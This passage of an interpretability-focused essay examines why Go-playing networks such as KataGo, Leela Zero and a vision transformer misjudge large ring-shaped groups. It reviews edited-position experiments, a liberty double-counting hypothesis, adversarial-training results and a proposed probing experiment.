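A network without any such concept should fail in ordinary positions too. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026) found roughly this in a language model. The model had to say whether a move puts a group in *atari*, which means leaving it with exactly one liberty. Each position was paired with an edited one in which the same move did not. The model answered "atari" for 73% of the originals and 60% of the edited positions, so the edit made little difference to its answers. It got both positions right in only 14.6% of pairs. Part of the problem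 could be that the model misunderstands the word "atari" rather than miscounts liberties, but the results show no sign of a reliable concept that fails only in strange positions.

KataGo's play in ordinary games depends on judging which groups will survive, and it does this better than any human. The lost games prove that something about the ring positions makes it lose, but they don't show which feature is responsible, because those positions also contain a large group, a small group trapped inside it, and a race between several groups to capture each other first.

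### Breaking the ring

Wu separated these possibilities by editing the position. In his case A, one player's group forms a closed ring around an enemy group, and KataGo evaluates the position incorrectly. In cases B and C, the inner group is still surrounded but the outer group no longer forms a closed ring, and KataGo evaluates the position correctly.

A *crosscut* makes this possible. Two black and two white stones fill a two-by-two square, with each colour on one diagonal. If Black's ring passes through that square, it has a gap there, because diagonal stones don't connect. White's inner group still can't escape, because Black's diagonal stones block it as well as connected stones would.

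According to Wu, the pattern held across many positions, whether most of the ring's liberties were outside it or shared with the inner group. This is strong evidence against the simpler explanations that KataGo can't judge surrounded groups or that it overlooks liberties inside a group. But Wu gave no count of positions, so it is hard to say how often exceptions might occur.

KataGo's network also predicts who will own each point at the end of the game, which makes these tests stronger. A change in the overall score could come from anywhere on the board, but the ownership output shows which group the network predicts will survive. Wu could watch that prediction change as he added or removed a single connection.

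Wang and colleagues made similar edits and described more exactly what stayed the same. In one position from a real game, they changed the colour of a single stone to break the ring. This changed the score by at most one point and left the winner, the best next moves, the fate of every group and all the liberty counts the same. Many versions of KataGo still evaluated the two boards very differently. They found the same result with a pair of boards built by hand.

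In the notation used earlier, Δ* is about zero and Δ is large. This counts against the idea that the network is insensitive to rings, because a network with no information about whether the ring was closed would have to give both boards the same score. Its output depends on the ring in a way that it shouldn't. But this doesn't mean the network encodes "this group is a ring" as a fact, since a faulty counting method could be affected by rings without identifying them.

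### Counting liberties from neighbour to neighbour

Wu hypothesised that the networks use a counting method of this kind. KataGo and the other programs he tested use *convolutional* networks, in which each step combines information from neighbouring points. To judge a long group, the network has to pass information along it over many steps. Wu suggested that the network in effect keeps a running count, adding each stone's liberties to the total from the stones on one side and passing the new total to the next stone.

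Let ℓ(i) be the number of liberties next to stone i, and suppose for simplicity that no liberty touches two stones of the group. The message from stone i to its neighbour j is

m(i→j) = ℓ(i) + Σ m(k→i),

where k runs over i's neighbours in the group other than j. Leaving out j prevents a stone from sending back what it has just received. The stone's estimate for the whole group is its own liberties plus all the incoming messages.

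In a row of four stones, A–B–C–D, with 1, 0, 2 and 1 liberties, the true total is 4. Starting from the right, D passes 1 to C, C passes 2 + 1 = 3 to B, and B passes 0 + 3 = 3 to A, which adds its own liberty to get 4. The other three stones also get 4, and further steps change nothing because the messages have reached the ends of the row.

If the same four stones form a square, D also touches A. Each stone has the same number of liberties as before, and the true total is still 4, but messages now reach A from both directions and continue around the square.

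| Steps | Estimate at A, stones in a row | Estimate at A, stones in a square |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 9 |
| 8 | 4 | 17 |

After three steps, A's count includes every other stone's liberties twice, once from each side. After four, it also includes A's own liberty again, and each further lap adds 8.

A real network would easily handle a square of four stones, because such small shapes are common and can be recognised in a few steps. Large rings are harder. Each of Leela Zero's 40 layers can carry information two points, so a message could travel 80 points, or four times around a ring of 20 stones. Stopping the count early would not solve the problem, because about ten steps would be right for that ring, but a row of 20 stones needs 19 steps for information to travel from one end to the other.

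The method is correct for any group that doesn't form a ring. To handle rings too, it would have to track which stones it had already counted, which would take more of the network's capacity. Wu estimated that large rings that are not already safe for another reason occur naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games. Training therefore does little to favor the more complicated method.

Miscounting eyes the same way could mislead the network even more. If the network counts a group's only eye twice, the group appears to have two, and groups with two eyes are always safe. This error would explain why KataGo is so confident about rings that are about to be captured.

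*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* expresses doubt that the hypothesis is a full explanation, because KataGo solves simpler problems that involve liberties inside a group. Wu replied that the hypothesis predicts this, since those problems contain no large ring.

Another difficulty is that KataGo receives liberty counts as part of its input, as Wang and colleagues note. The hypothesis could still hold, because the number of liberties is often not what matters. A group with two liberties can take three moves to capture if the opponent first needs a preparatory move, and the network has to compute that number itself. But the supplied counts make literal double-counting of liberties less likely in KataGo than in Leela Zero, which receives only the stones.

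Wu said he was more than 70% confident that his account was right in outline, but wrote that he held it "without explicit evidence or confirmation". When RobertJasiek, in *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, asked how anyone could know what the network had generalised without reverse-engineering it, Wu answered, "Definitely it's not proven!" He mentioned a colleague's unpublished work on KataGo's activations, and his own experiment with networks too shallow to carry information across the board. In those networks, he could see how far information about an eye spread along a group before more distant stones no longer counted as safe. This supports the part of the hypothesis about passing information along a group, but does not test whether the information goes round a ring more than once.

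### Two channels in layer 26

To find the source of the error, Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's activations on each ring position with those on the edited version. In layer 26, two or three of the 256 channels differed strongly across the whole board, while earlier layers showed nothing comparable.

Two other pairs of positions served as checks. In one, the ring was safe whether or not it was closed, and the same channels differed less. In the other, a small edit left an already broken ring broken, and the channels showed no unusual difference. The same channels also differed when the older KataGo and a version trained on ring positions evaluated the same ring.

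These channels may only carry the network's evaluation of the game, rather than detect rings. Breaking a doomed ring changes that evaluation a great deal. Breaking a safe one should change it less, and the edit to an already broken ring should hardly change it at all. The channels show the same pattern. The differences also cover the whole board, and their sign depends on whose turn it is, as expected if the channels recorded who was winning.

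Another pair of positions could separate the two readings. These positions would differ in who is winning for an ordinary reason, such as whether a large group without a ring is saved or lost. If the channels differ as much as before, they probably represent the network's judgment of who is winning. Wang and colleagues say that these channels may not be the root of the problem, and they did not ablate or patch them, so the comparison does not establish what the score depends on.

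### Training on ring positions

If KataGo misjudges rings because it rarely sees them, showing it more of them should help. In December 2022, its developers began using ring positions as the starting point for 0.08% of its practice games. Wu chose the positions by hand and included versions of the same group with different numbers of liberties. The share of games later grew to a few tenths of a percent.

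Within two months, the network's evaluations of many ring positions had changed greatly. Most of the improvement was in positions a few moves before the capture, and Wu expected it to spread gradually to earlier ones. By May 2023, the original adversary won 118 of 2,000 games against the network without search, and none of 400 when the network used search.

Wu saw the rapid change as support for his view that a shortage of examples had caused the problem. It is good evidence for that view but weak evidence about double-counting, because almost any faulty rule would improve with training on the cases where it fails.

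The improvement was also narrow. Wang and colleagues trained their adversary further against the new KataGo, and the adversary began to win again. Tseng and colleagues repeated this against later versions. In a separate experiment, they had KataGo and an adversary take turns training against each other for nine rounds.

| KataGo version | Training on rings | Simulations per move | Games won by the latest adversary |
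|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | None | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | 5 months | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | 1 year | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024 | 1.4 years | 4,096 | 75% |
| May 2024 | 1.4 years | 65,536 | 56% |
| Separate experiment | Nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |

Each version of KataGo faced a different adversary, so the rise from 47% to 75% doesn't mean that KataGo was getting worse. All of these attacks used rings, but the ring that beat the May 2024 version was larger and more oblong, and others differed in the shape of the inner group. People find them all about equally easy to defend against. *Positional adversarial training*, the researchers' collection of example games, includes a win by Pelrine with the larger ring against the December 2023 version, after only two failed attempts.

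The retrained networks seem to have learned to recognise the kinds of ring they had practised on. If they had learned that a ring's liberties count once, like any other group's, changing the ring's size should not have mattered much. Tseng and colleagues similarly write that what the networks learned does not seem to carry over smoothly from one kind of ring to another.

These win rates don't measure how many rings KataGo misjudges, though. Training an adversary is a search for whatever weakness remains, like Lan and colleagues' search for harmful "meaningless" stones, so the adversary can win often even if the network judges most rings correctly. Its win rate also depends on which version of KataGo it was trained against. Extra training against the May 2023 version reduced the same adversary's win rate against the June 2022 version from 97% to 56%, although the older network's judgement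 of rings had not changed. A better measure would be the average size of Δ before and after retraining, on a fixed set of matched pairs with ring shapes that never appeared in training.

One of Tseng and colleagues' attacks worked without a ring. It led KataGo to give away two stones that it could not recapture because Go's rules forbid repeating an earlier position. KataGo's input marks the moves this rule forbids, but KataGo still lost 91% of the games with 512 simulations per move. As with liberties, giving a network a fact does not ensure that it uses the fact properly.

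### A network without convolutions

Tseng and colleagues also tested whether convolution causes the problem by training a *vision transformer* to play Go. This type of network divides the board into small patches and lets any patch receive information from any other in a single layer. Theirs learned entirely from games against itself. With 65,536 simulations per move, it played at about the level of the best humans, and it won two of three games against professionals.

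The transformer also misjudged rings. The original adversary, which had never played against it, won 2.5% of games when the transformer used 512 simulations. After further training, an adversary won 78% of games when the transformer used 65,536 simulations. Pelrine also beat it with a ring. The transformer even misjudged a hand-built ring on an 11×11 board, where information has a shorter distance to travel.

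The result shows that a network can have this weakness without convolution. *Vision transformer*, the researchers' page on these games, goes further and says that the result rules out convolution as the root cause. But convolution could still contribute to KataGo's error, because two networks can make the same mistake for different reasons. The result did not refute a prediction by Wu, who had said beforehand that he had no idea whether a transformer would do better.

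A transformer could also have learned a rule like the one Wu described. It can send information across the board in one layer, but it must still identify which stones belong to a winding group, and nothing in its design prevents it from counting a liberty twice when information about it arrives by two routes. So the result weakens the part of Wu's explanation that attributes the problem to convolution, but not the part about rare examples.

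In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, Wu pointed out that the attack on the transformer is still an attack on a ring. The shared weakness may therefore come from the way these programs train. A program that plays only against itself rarely faces an opponent that deliberately builds rings, and more self-play does not help. Tseng and colleagues found that both the transformer and a small convolutional network became more vulnerable to the original adversary as they grew stronger during training.

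The transformer was trained for only 563 GPU-days, compared with more than 40,000 for the May 2024 KataGo. It also had only 16 layers, and Tseng and colleagues do not rule out that a much deeper one would succeed. KataGo's software now supports transformers, which makes it easier to test one with longer training.

A mixture of the two designs has done better. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* presents a network that alternates convolutional and transformer blocks. It reduced the average squared error in recognising ring patterns from 2.58 to 1.07, and the attack probability against an adversary program fell from 70% to 24%. Tseng and colleagues describe the design as more robust but still vulnerable on ring positions from the original attack. An adversary trained against the new network would be a harder test, since KataGo's retrained versions also did well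 until adversaries were trained against them.

### What the networks probably learned

These networks evaluate ordinary groups extremely well, and they evaluate encircling groups correctly after someone breaks the ring. This does not fit the claim that they have no concept of a group or a liberty. They may still fail to represent rings, as Tseng and colleagues claim more narrowly, but that claim rests on lost games, which are evidence about how a network uses information rather than what its activations contain.

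Both KataGo and the transformer apparently lacked a rule that worked for every kind of ring. A shortage of examples of rings probably explains why they never learned one. This does not mean they had the correct concept and merely lacked examples, since a network with the correct rule should not need examples of each new kind.

The best explanation is an approximate concept. The networks appear to judge groups in a way that works for almost every group in normal play but fails for large rings. The failure is more specific than unfamiliarity with rings, since breaking the ring with one stone usually restores a sensible evaluation. Double-counting would explain this well, but none of these studies measured a count inside a network.

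Leela Zero would be the best network in which to look for an inflated liberty count, because it makes the same error and receives no liberty counts as input. An experimenter could train a probe at each layer to read the number of liberties of large groups that contain no ring, then apply it to matched boards, one with the ring closed and one with it broken. If Wu is right, the probe's count should be too high for the closed ring, and the excess should grow in later layers. A second probe, for something unrelated such as the number of enemy stones on the board, should remain accurate on both boards. If it doesn't, the unfamiliar position may be confusing the probes. The experimenter would then take the activity that encodes the count on the broken-ring board and patch it into the network as it evaluates the closed ring. If the network stops treating the doomed ring as safe, its evaluation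 depends on the inflated count. If the count is correct on both boards and the evaluations still differ, the mistake lies elsewhere, perhaps in how the network counts eyes.
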